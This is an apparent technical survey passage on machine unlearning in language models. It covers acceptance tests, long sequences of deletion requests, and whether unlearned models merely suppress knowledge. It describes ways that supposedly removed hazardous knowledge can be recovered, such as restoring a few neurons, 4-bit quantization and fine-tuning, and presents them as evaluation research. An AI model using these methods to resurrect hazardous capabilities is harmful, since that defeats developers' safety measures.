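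Written answers take longer to produce and are harder to mark. A program can check the final number in a word problem, but open-ended answers usually require another model as judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the test results. An acceptance test should therefore include some questions with exact answers.

### Variation between runs

Repeating an unlearning run can produce a different model even when the settings look identical. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, traced one case to gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding activations during training and recalculating them to compute gradients. This technique is unrelated to saved checkpoints, and in exact arithmetic it would not change the result.

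Scholten and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-3B with and without the technique, keeping the random seed and all other settings fixed. The curves for forgetting and retained capability were entirely different. They don't identify the exact cause. Tiny rounding differences might be enough, because their method trains the model on answers it has just generated. A single different token changes the next piece of training text, and the runs can then drift further apart. Methods that train on fixed text may be less sensitive.

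Because results vary with the random seed, one trial run is a poor guide to the next. The test of a particular checkpoint is no less reliable, since it examines the weights as they are. After unlearning with five different seeds, the Llama model averaged 59.2% on MMLU with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, compared with 60.4% before any fine-tuning. Part of that loss may come from the fine-tuning that first taught the model about the TOFU authors. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about a third of such runs would pass a test that allows a one-point drop from the original score. Adding test questions would measure each model more accurately but would not reduce the variation between runs.

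Timing also makes the tests less reliable. In single runs, retained capability dropped sharply in the epoch when the model's answers to the forget questions collapsed, then quickly recovered. An update that would fail a test in that epoch might pass one soon afterwards. The number of generated answers per question affected when the collapse occurred, so a testing schedule that avoids the drop in one setting may coincide with it in another.

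Rollback should restore the memory settings along with the random state and the optimizer's state. If the run resumes from a checkpoint on different hardware or with gradient checkpointing newly switched on, the second attempt may differ from the first in more than its step length.

### A test design and its cost

These problems are a reason to use different tests at different times. Suppose the owner expects 50 candidate updates and randomly splits MMLU's questions into a working half and a final half of 7,000 each.

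The owner should check the acceptance test before the run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For unlearning, a useful second check is to run the test on a model that the owner has deliberately damaged. A test that rejects the unchanged model or accepts the damaged one needs repair.

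Every candidate then gets a quick test, which consists of a drift check and 1,000 questions newly drawn from the working half. The paired standard error is about 0.7 points, which is too large for a narrow tolerance, so the limit should be loose, for example three points. A harmless candidate would almost never fail this test, and a model that had begun to collapse almost always would.

After every ten candidates, the program tests the current model on all 7,000 working questions, 500 problems that require written answers, and extra questions on subjects close to the removed topic. If the model fails, the program returns to the last model that passed this broader test. To keep the combined false-acceptance rate of five such tests at 5%, the measured loss on the 7,000 questions must be at least about 0.6 points below the tolerance. With a one-point tolerance, a model can therefore pass only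 if its measured loss is at most 0.4 points, and a model that had truly lost half a point would fail about two times in three. With a two-point tolerance, the same model would almost never fail. An owner who wants a one-point tolerance therefore needs more questions or has to accept many false rejections.

The half of the questions reserved for the final test stays unused until the run ends. This leaves fewer questions for the working tests, but it gives a final score that the search could not have optimized for. The final test also needs new written problems and new rewordings of the forget questions. Testing whether the removed knowledge comes back after further training requires separate experiments.

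The program can store the original model's answers, so it needs to generate them only once. If a written answer takes as long as 30 multiple-choice answers, the candidates' main tests take about as long as 160,000 multiple-choice answers. Running the full set on all 50 candidates would take about as long as 1.1 million, or roughly seven times as long. But with the faster schedule, the program may have to discard up to ten updates when a candidate fails the broader test.

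The final test gives an unbiased result only once. If the model fails and the owner adjusts the run to do better on the same questions, the final half becomes another working set. The owner can plan a second attempt in advance and make both tests stricter. For the edit from session 8, Fan, He and colleagues planned up to two tests and required a p-value below 0.0294 in each, instead of 0.05. Without such a plan, another attempt needs new questions.

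## Experiments with long sequences of deletion requests

A developer who accepts deletion requests has to unlearn many times. Each request starts from a model that earlier requests have already changed, so losses too small to notice after one request can add up. If each of 300 requests lowers the model's MMLU score by 0.05 points, the final score is 15 points lower.

Losses add up fastest when the updates point the same way. In the worked example with damage 4x², a request that moves the model by 0.005 causes damage of 0.0001. If 300 such requests move it in the same direction, x reaches 1.5 and the damage is 9. If they all move it at right angles to one another, and the curvature is the same in each direction, the total damage is only 0.03.

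A forget loss with no end point, such as the one used in gradient ascent, makes this worse. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model towards a fixed target, calculated by subtracting a constant from the score of each token to be forgotten. With a constant of 3, a probability of 0.9 becomes a target of 0.31. But if a second request contains the same text and the program calculates the target from the current model, the target falls to 0.02. A sequence of requests therefore also needs a rule for repeated text.

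None of the methods below runs the full cycle on a language model, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

### FIT and 300 requests

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 deletion requests in a row. They used GPT-4o to write 600 samples, divided equally between invented personal records, imitation copyrighted material, and harmful text such as rumours. They fine-tuned each of five models on all 600 samples, then had it unlearn half of them one at a time, measuring the results after every 60 requests.

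Two scores compare the unlearned model with a model fine-tuned only on the retained samples. Let F be the unlearned model's result on the forgotten samples, a combination of answer probability, word overlap and token accuracy, and F* the comparison model's result. The forgetting score is

max(0, 1 − |F/F* − 1|)

and the retention score applies the same formula to the retained samples. A score of 1 is a perfect match. If F* is 0.40, the unlearned model scores 0.75 whether F is 0.30 or 0.50, so a low score can mean too much forgetting as well as too little. For intermediate stages, Xu and colleagues estimated the comparison model's results by interpolation.

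The table shows the chat version of Llama-2-7B after 300 requests. MMLU and GSM8K scores are percentages.

| Method | Forgetting score | Retention score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 47.3 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.03 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.46 | 36.6 | 5.8 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.77 | 0.72 | 41.0 | 20.0 |
| NPO + KL term | 0.89 | 0.82 | 42.7 | 21.2 |
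| FIT | 0.94 | 0.98 | 47.0 | 26.4 |

Gradient ascent reduced the model's performance almost to chance. FIT, the method Xu and colleagues propose, stayed within a point of the comparison model on both general tests, and its forgetting score was at least 0.92 at all five stages.

FIT did less well on larger models. On Llama-3-8B, its final MMLU score was only 0.4 points below the comparison model's, but its retention score was 0.71. On Qwen3-14B, its MMLU score was 0.8 points lower and its GSM8K score was 10.6 points lower. Both models would have passed an acceptance test based on MMLU alone.

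### How FIT limits the damage

FIT has no acceptance test and never restores earlier weights. It tries to prevent damage through three choices that it makes for each request.

First, the program filters out repetition. It splits the request into chunks and compares each one with text from earlier requests. It skips a chunk that closely resembles earlier text, unless removing that chunk from the request noticeably changes the model's average loss. This exception is meant to catch cases such as sentences that differ only in a person's name. Xu and colleagues describe an attack in which someone floods the developer with deletion requests to ruin the model. Filtering should also weaken this attack if the requests are similar.

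The program then chooses a forget loss based on how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in the numerical representation of the request's text. It trains on random labels if the sensitivity is low, uses NPO if it is medium, and adds a KL term to NPO if it is high. Finally, it switches off each layer in turn, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and updates only the quarter of the layers with the largest effect (8 of 32 in Llama-2-7B).

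Xu and colleagues removed each part separately on Llama-3-8B:

| Version | Forgetting score | Retention score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |
| Without filtering | 0.66 | 0.63 | 64.2 | 55.7 |
| Without layer selection | 0.40 | 0.48 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| Without choice of loss | 0.14 | 0.07 | 62.4 | 14.1 |

Choosing the loss appears to matter most, but this comparison probably exaggerates its effect, and the evidence for layer selection is clearer. A model trained using NPO with a KL term, without any of FIT's three parts, ended with scores of 0.59 and 0.60 and solved 53.0% of GSM8K problems. The version of FIT that did not choose between losses did far worse, even though it kept filtering and layer selection, so it probably used a harsher loss throughout. The experiment does not show how much better it is to switch between losses than to always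 use the gentle one.

### A gradient check after every deletion

Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, do include a rule for failed updates. Their method removes one training example at a time. After each removal, it takes a Newton update, which uses second derivatives to move towards the minimum of the loss on the remaining data. That minimum is the model that retraining would produce. The program then calculates the gradient g of this loss at the new weights and accepts them if

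‖g‖ ≤ μτ

Here τ is the permitted distance from the retrained weights, and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss in any direction. Because the curvature is at least μ everywhere, a gradient this small guarantees that the distance is at most τ. Each check bounds the distance to the model that retraining would produce now, so errors from earlier deletions count toward τ every time.

If the check still fails after a set number of Newton updates, the program continues with gradient descent with Armijo backtracking on the retained data until the check passes. It does not restore a checkpoint or reject the deletion request.

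The fixed number of Newton updates per deletion depends on which copy of the model the developer keeps and what the certificate covers. As in Guo and Cao's method, the developer publishes a copy with random noise added. One update is enough if the developer can keep the noiseless copy for the next deletion and certifies each release separately. It takes two if the developer keeps only the noisy copy, or if the certificate must cover all releases together because someone could compare them. If both conditions apply, it takes three. For the same τ, certifying 300 releases together also needs about 17 times as much noise as certifying each one separately.

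Shang and colleagues tested the strictest case on logistic regression with 300 weights and 1,200 examples. Before the updates for the 300th deletion, the model was on average about 3,350τ from the retrained weights, largely because of the noise in the previous release. The first Newton update reduced the distance to 139τ, and the accepted model was 0.03τ away. The check guarantees a small final error, so the more informative result is how rarely the fallback was needed: only 14 times in a separate experiment with 3,000 deletions.

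The guarantees cover regularised convex models, such as ridge and logistic regression, under assumptions that include normally distributed inputs. They don't cover neural networks, or deletion requests that someone chooses after seeing earlier releases. In a language model, the check could pass before the model has forgotten anything, because the gradient on the retained data may already be close to zero. A language model therefore needs a separate test of forgetting, and a rule for stopping if the program finds no acceptable model.

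### Whether forgetting gets harder

Long sequences of deletion requests can weaken forgetting as well as damage other abilities. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this with image classifiers in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*. They use "plasticity collapse" for two failures that can occur while the model still works well: later requests remove less, or the model again recognises images it had forgotten, without further training on them.

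The experiments tested five unlearning methods. When each request covered a random 1% of the training images, accuracy on the last request's images was about 33.2% higher on average than when the same method handled a single request. When each request covered a whole class, three methods forgot later classes less well. With the other two, random labelling and a variant called SalUn that changes only selected weights, the model forgot new classes but partly recovered classes it had forgotten earlier. In one SalUn run, it recovered most of the classes from requests 35 to 60.

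The results for removing whole classes are more convincing than those for removing random images. Higher accuracy on randomly removed images does not always mean worse forgetting, because a retrained model would still recognise many of them, as it does other images it has never seen. A model retrained without a class would not assign any image to that class, so its accuracy on the removed images would be zero.

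Shi and colleagues explain both failures with a linear model. If successive forget sets share a direction in weight space, each step of gradient ascent multiplies the weights' component along it by at least 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0.05, 60 requests multiply it by about 19. To keep the weights from growing without limit, later updates must either avoid that direction, which weakens new forgetting, or reverse earlier movement along it, which can bring old knowledge back. They prove the growth under the stated conditions, but its link to the two failures is an interpretation. This interpretation fits the measurements, since updates became smaller and less aligned with the shared direction as forgetting worsened.

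Shi and colleagues expect the mechanism to apply to language models but did not test any. FIT's results neither confirm nor rule out that expectation. Its forgetting score stayed almost level on Llama-2-7B but fell from 0.90 to 0.73 on Llama-3-8B. That score covers all previous requests together and treats too much and too little forgetting alike, so it cannot show whether late requests failed or content removed by early requests came back.

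A developer can guard against both by testing a sample of all earlier requests after each new one. This is difficult in practice because the tests require questions about material that people wanted deleted. Shi and colleagues also suggest monitoring the share of each update that lies along the shared direction. But they calculated that direction from the complete sequence, so a live monitor would have to estimate it from the updates so far.

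### Leaving the weights unchanged

GUARD-IT avoids accumulated damage to the weights by never changing them. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) group the forget documents by topic and store the model's average activations for each group. A small text encoder compares each question with the groups. If the question is similar enough to at least one group, GUARD-IT rotates the model's activations away from the stored direction without changing their length. Otherwise, the model runs unmodified.

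The GUARD-IT paper tests successive requests by dividing 5% of the TOFU authors' data into ten equal parts and removing one part per round from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. GUARD-IT's combined score for forgetting and utility stayed at 0.62 and 0.61. Among the methods that change the weights, the score had fallen to zero by the tenth round for 8 of 16 combinations of method and model size.

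After every round, Turani and colleagues tested all ten parts, including those that no request had covered yet. The score stayed constant as requests arrived, so the method must already have been suppressing authors whose removal nobody had requested. The researchers explain that the authors share topics, so the program finds the same groups from six parts as from ten. The constant score therefore shows that the method is stable, but not that each new request had its own effect.

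GUARD-IT's main advantage is that a developer can easily reverse it by editing the stored groups or deleting them all. However, it suppresses the knowledge without removing it from the weights, so anyone who has the weights or can remove the stored vectors gets the original model back. It therefore suits only models that users reach through the developer's servers. The vectors also need protection because they come from the forgotten data. The similarity check recognised only 86% of the forget questions, and the rest reached the unmodified model.

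### Refusing, retrying or batching a failed request

None of these experiments compares policies for failed requests in a language model, so the following is untested reasoning.

If the owner allows a total loss of two MMLU points over 300 requests, an equal share is about 0.007 points per request. The standard error for a paired comparison on all of MMLU is about 0.2 points, so a test of that size can't show whether a single request stayed within its share. The program could run a drift check after each request and the full tests after every 60. If a block of 60 fails, the program can find the last acceptable model by binary search, provided it kept all 60 checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion parameters, their weights take up 960 GB.

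If the tolerance isn't divided equally among requests, early ones can use it all up, and later ones then fail only because they came later. Refusing the later requests protects the model but leaves the data in place, which may be acceptable for an optional safety improvement but not for a valid legal demand. For a legal demand, the developer could temporarily suppress the answers with a method like GUARD-IT while preparing an exact replay of training without the data.

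A retry can change the loss or the layers as well as the step length. Repeating the same attempt after further requests is unlikely to help, because less of the tolerance will remain and forgetting may have become harder. It makes more sense after a repair has restored some capability.

Batching combines waiting requests into one forget set. The program can then remove repeated text once and look for an update that serves all of the requests, but people wait longer and one difficult request can make the whole batch fail. If a single request in a batch of 16 causes the failure, four more trials on successively smaller groups can identify it. If every request adds a little damage, splitting the batch won't isolate a single cause, and the owner needs a better method or a wider tolerance.

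### Undoing one request among many

An owner may also want to undo a request that has already passed, for example because it was fraudulent. Restoring the checkpoint from before request 120 of 300 also undoes the 180 requests after it. The program then has to process those requests again from a different starting point, and some that passed before may now fail.

Undoing request 120 by subtracting its stored change keeps the later updates, but it may bring back other forgotten knowledge that depends on the same directions. The resulting model therefore has to pass tests on retained capability and on every other deletion request still in force.

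Filtering can make one deletion request depend on another. If request 200 repeated a passage from request 120, FIT would have skipped it as already forgotten, and undoing request 120 would then restore a passage that a second person wanted removed. The program therefore has to record which request each skipped passage relied on, and process the passage again if that request is undone. A similar problem occurs after an ordinary rollback if the failed request stays in the filter's history, because FIT will skip later requests for the same text although the model never forgot it.

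Even GUARD-IT can have this problem, since several requests may share a group. If the remaining documents produce the same groups, the similarity check will still catch questions about the person whose request the owner has withdrawn. The owner should therefore ask the model those questions again before treating the request as undone.

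## Whether models that pass the tests have forgotten

When a model fails every question about a subject, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but not show up in the answers. Most acceptance tests check only the answers, so a model can pass in either case. If the knowledge is only suppressed, further training, compression or a differently worded question may bring it back.

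The cycle may even favour suppression. Removing a fact from weights that are also used for other subjects tends to make the model worse on those subjects, while an update that blocks the fact only when its topic comes up may do very little damage. Suppose half of the candidate updates remove knowledge, half suppress it, and all reach the same score on the forget questions. If 20% of the removing updates and 90% of the suppressing ones stay within the tolerance, rollback discards most of the updates that would have removed the knowledge, and 82% of the accepted updates are suppressing ones.

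This is a hypothesis. No published experiment appears to compare how easily knowledge returns after unlearning with and without an acceptance test. The available evidence is about its premise, that unlearning methods that do little damage to a model tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

### Signs that low damage goes with hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. After unlearning, they retrained each model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others that could not be inferred from those. When unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact, the model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy. The retraining could not have taught it the facts in the test, so most of them must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

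Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, looked for such knowledge inside public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Shone and Dunlap used the usual scoring by the letters A to D and also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Accuracy on the letter test had fallen towards the level of guessing. But in 14 of 23 models, the correct text ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

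A correct ranking is weaker evidence than a correct written answer. A model that had never read the hazardous text might also beat the 25% expected from guessing, because some correct answers follow from general knowledge or sound more plausible. Shone and Dunlap got stronger evidence from experiments in which they changed individual neurons. A neuron here is a unit in a feed-forward layer that adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the signal passing through the model. One of the models had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning moved some correct answers back into first place, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

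Shone and Dunlap describe two ways in which the models hid their knowledge:

- **Disruption on the topic.** Certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but stayed weak on other text. The resulting noise disrupted the calculation of the answer.
- **Suppression near the output.** After gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) or TAR (which trains against simulated relearning), the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it in the last ones. Neurons that were active on all kinds of text became much stronger, so ordinary text suffered too.

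The methods that scored best on the standard test disrupted the model's processing of the topic. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), an informal research note, had already described RMU in similar terms, as flooding the model's internal signal with junk in hazardous contexts. An acceptance test would probably favour this kind of update, since neurons that are largely inactive on unrelated text cause little drift there. Suppression near the output also affects unrelated text, so a drift limit is more likely to reject it. The drift limit would not show whether the knowledge was gone in either case.

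The count of 14 models may be too low. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct text ranked first on only 32% to 47% of questions. 凤凰网 reports that this share rose to between 72% and 84% after Shone and Dunlap reversed one shared component of the change in the model's internal signal. If these percentages refer to the same questions as the main count, these models fell short of "most questions" and were among the nine that seemed to have forgotten.

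Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that truly removed the hazardous information might do badly on current tests, because that information is connected to other subjects. They would rather isolate it during training. Their experiments do not settle whether removing it after training can work. Inc. Russia, a business publication, points out that the results apply to particular models and methods and do not prove complete removal impossible. The researchers also did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

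### Signs that removal need not do more damage

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that damage and shallow forgetting can have the same cause. An ordinary update changes activity patterns that many subjects share, which harms the other subjects and leaves what is specific to the target fact largely in place. Their method removes the most common patterns in the activations and gradients before calculating the update. They report that the forgetting resists recovery and that general performance stays intact.

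Propose-Then-Project Unlearning also fits the hypothesis poorly, since it lost the least on MMLU in its own WMDP comparison and kept more of its forgetting after further training than RMU or ASU did. In both cases the evidence comes from the method's designers, but it suggests that the effect of an acceptance test depends on which updates are proposed. A limit on damage need not select for suppression if every proposed update is specific to the target. It probably will if only some are and the test of forgetting cannot distinguish removal from suppression.

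### Suppressed, removed or ruined

Retraining a model and measuring what returns seems a natural test for hidden knowledge, but the result is easy to misread. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define two outcomes by comparing a score E for the original model θ₀, the unlearned model θ_u and the model after relearning θ_r:

- reversible forgetting: E(θ_u) ≪ E(θ_r) ≈ E(θ₀)
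- irreversible forgetting: E(θ_u) ≈ E(θ_r) ≪ E(θ₀)

In their stricter sense, irreversible forgetting must also leave performance on the retain set and unrelated abilities near their original levels, because otherwise a ruined model would count as a success.

They applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. The forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. They gave the model up to 100 requests in succession, then trained it again briefly. The table shows the percentage accuracies for three of the methods after 100 requests, at two learning rates. Random labelling trains the model on random answers instead of the real ones.

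| Method and learning rate | Forget set after unlearning | After relearning | Retain set after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | – | 65.5 | – |
| Random labels, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| Random labels, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
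| NPO, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| NPO, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |

The two models trained on random labels looked equally broken after unlearning. The one trained with the lower learning rate recovered almost everything, including the abilities it was meant to keep, while the one trained with the higher rate recovered almost nothing. None of these runs produced a model that permanently lost the forget set and kept the rest, which is what an owner would want.

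To see what distinguished the cases, Xu and colleagues compared the models' activations layer by layer. They used

- PCA similarity, which compares the main directions in which activations vary from one text to another;
- PCA shift, which measures how far the activations have moved along such directions;
- centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models group the same texts;
- Fisher information for each weight.

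The directions and groupings largely survived when forgetting was reversible, even though accuracy had collapsed, but changed a great deal when it was irreversible. Xu and colleagues explain that small changes near the output can make a model answer badly while leaving the features in earlier layers intact. Their measures can help an owner tell a suppressed model from a ruined one, but they don't identify selective removal, because a fact could disappear without much effect on the overall pattern of activations.

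The choice of relearning text matters too. In their single-request experiments, Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the forget set, so the model could have learned the material from scratch. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by testing facts that the retraining did not include. Another control is to give the same training to a model that never knew the facts and count only the difference between the two models as recovery.

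Resistance to recovery should also be judged alongside retained capability. Of Xu and colleagues' two gradient-ascent models, the one trained at the higher rate regained only 2.1 points on the forget set, while the other regained 70.9. The first model resisted relearning only because it could hardly do anything, yet a ranking by resistance alone would put it ahead.

Ataee and Triantafillou's evaluation framework, TRIAGE, examines where an update takes effect. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the prediction loss over a body of text, then calculates the relative change in that average after unlearning. It does this for three kinds of text: the target, neighbouring material that should survive, and general writing. If the values barely change for any of them, TRIAGE classes the update as having no real effect. If general writing is affected about as much as the target's domain,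 it classes the update as globally destructive. Otherwise, the class depends on whether the values changed more for the target or for the neighbouring text.

On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed the values by 7.05% on target text, 6.04% on neighbouring text and 0.24% on general text. Perplexity rose roughly 10,000-fold on target text and 100-fold on neighbouring text, but did not change on general text. A drift test that used only general text would have missed the severe damage on neighbouring text. TRIAGE classes this update as partially localised, but the uncertainty ranges for target and neighbouring text overlap, so the label could easily change with another sample. Ataee and Triantafillou also caution that a large change on target text does not prove removal.

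### Resisting relearning without losing the ability to learn

A model can pass ordinary capability tests and still resist relearning for the wrong reason. It may answer existing questions as well as before but respond weakly to any further training. Li, Tao and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks plasticity and designed Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU) to preserve it. UMU starts from a model that another method has already unlearned and proceeds in five steps:

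1. Train a copy of the protected model on the target material for a few steps, and record the weight change Δ.
2. Add Δ to the protected model and to a frozen reference, which is the unlearned model without protection.
3. Train the protection, a small adapter, so that the updated protected model still fails on the target and matches the updated reference on retained text.
4. Repeat with new recordings, saving checkpoints along the way.
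5. Give the saved checkpoints short trials on new tasks, choose one on the results, and merge its adapter into the weights.

The important choice is to update the reference as well. Suppose ordinary learning raises the probability of a retained token from 0.5 to 0.7. If the reference stays at 0.5, the updated model incurs a KL penalty of about 0.09 nats, counting all other tokens as one alternative, and training will push the probability back down. Giving the reference the same update moves it to 0.7 too, so the penalty is zero. The model is then penalized only for changes that the protection itself causes. It does no harm if the reference recovers answers on the forget set, because the two models are compared only on retained text.

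Li, Tao and colleagues tested UMU on the TOFU and FaithUn benchmarks with Llama and Qwen models. Across 12 combinations of unlearning method, benchmark and model family, UMU reduced recovery by an average of 28.8 points after training on a tenth of the forget set and 9.9 points after training on harmless material. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. In the paper's abstract, the 28.8-point figure is 30.4 and the number of unlearning methods is four instead of three, but the other two results are the same.

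Their comparison with an unchanged reference is more informative than these averages. With that reference, recovery was similarly low, but accuracy on new tasks fell below that of the unprotected unlearned model. Both versions would have scored about the same on a check that measured only recovery. UMU uses learning trials to choose the checkpoint, which probably also helps explain the gain on new tasks.

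The results show that the model resists the kinds of retraining used in the experiments, but they don't show that the target was removed. UMU trains against recorded attempts to relearn the target, and the test on a tenth of the forget set is a similar attempt. Longer training or different material might recover more. UMU also has no limit on total damage and doesn't return to the last accepted model, so it provides only indirect evidence about the cycle.

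### When suppression is enough

For some purposes, it may not matter whether the knowledge is still there. Users who can only send a model questions through the developer's interface cannot retrain it or change its neurons. A developer who has promised only that the model will not explain how to break into computer systems can keep that promise by suppressing the answers. Suppression may also preserve more of the model's ordinary knowledge of cybersecurity, which defenders need.

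The argument depends on the suppression working against anything users can type. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study at Microsoft, found that standard tests can suggest successful forgetting even when changed questions and strategic prompts show otherwise. Recovering knowledge this way requires no access to the weights, so an owner who relies on suppression needs adversarial questions as well as ordinary rewordings in the acceptance test.

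An interface may also let customers train their own version of the model. IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies* (2026) describes a study in which further training of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 recovered up to 90% of the text of some copyrighted books. The study shows that controlling the interface is not enough if the developer also sells training through it. The companies had suppressed such output through safety training rather than unlearning, so an unlearned model might behave differently.

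Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits before release to save memory, which can accidentally undo suppression. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports that reducing weights to 4 bits can recover a substantial share of supposedly forgotten knowledge. Small weight changes may vanish in the rounding. For example, if two adjacent values on the 4-bit scale are 0.10 and 0.20, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.11 to 0.13, both round to 0.10, so the compressed weight is the same with or without unlearning. If users will get the compressed model, the acceptance test should run on that version.

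Suppression is unsuitable if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. It also does not fulfill a promise to delete someone's data, however well the interface blocks the answers.

### Adding a recovery check to the acceptance test

Comparing the probabilities of full answers, as Shone and Dunlap did, is the addition that takes the least computation. It requires no training, and the program can run it on every candidate, although scoring four texts takes roughly four times as many passes through the model as scoring one set of letters. It would have exposed many of the models that seemed to have forgotten on the letter test, but a low score does not prove removal, as the results for K-FADE and CUT suggest.

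A fuller check trains a temporary copy of the candidate and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. The training material should include some related to the target and some harmless text, and the questions should cover facts that neither contains. The owner would accept the candidate only if

- recovery stays below a limit fixed in advance;
- the candidate's retained capability, before this training, is within the tolerance;
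- the copy learns an unrelated new task about as well as a copy of the original model does.

After the check, the program deletes the copy, which may contain the restored knowledge.

The added training time depends mainly on how often the program runs the check. Suppose the cycle tests 50 candidates of 20 training steps each, and one check consists of six runs of 32 steps (three kinds of text, each with two random seeds), or 192 steps in total. Checking every candidate would add 9,600 steps to the original 1,000. If all steps take equally long, checking every tenth candidate would add 960 steps and nearly double the training time, while a single check at the end would add 19%. Full training of the copy also needs memory for its weights, optimizer state and activations. Training only an adapter needs much less memory but may underestimate what full training could recover.

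Checking at intervals is probably the best compromise, because a failed check at the end could invalidate the whole run. The owner should reserve one kind of retraining for the final model. Otherwise the search may settle on updates that resist only the kinds of retraining used in the interval checks. This final check could be added to the criteria that Gulati and Wunder use to audit finished models.

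If a candidate fails because knowledge returns, halving the step is unlikely to help, because the smaller update would still only suppress the knowledge. The program needs either a different source of candidates or more unlearning steps past the forgetting target. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, 200 extra steps made the forgetting last much better. Either change may damage more of what the model should keep. If no candidate passes both the recovery check and the limit on damage, the owner can raise the tolerance, keep the model behind an interface, or retrain it without the data.
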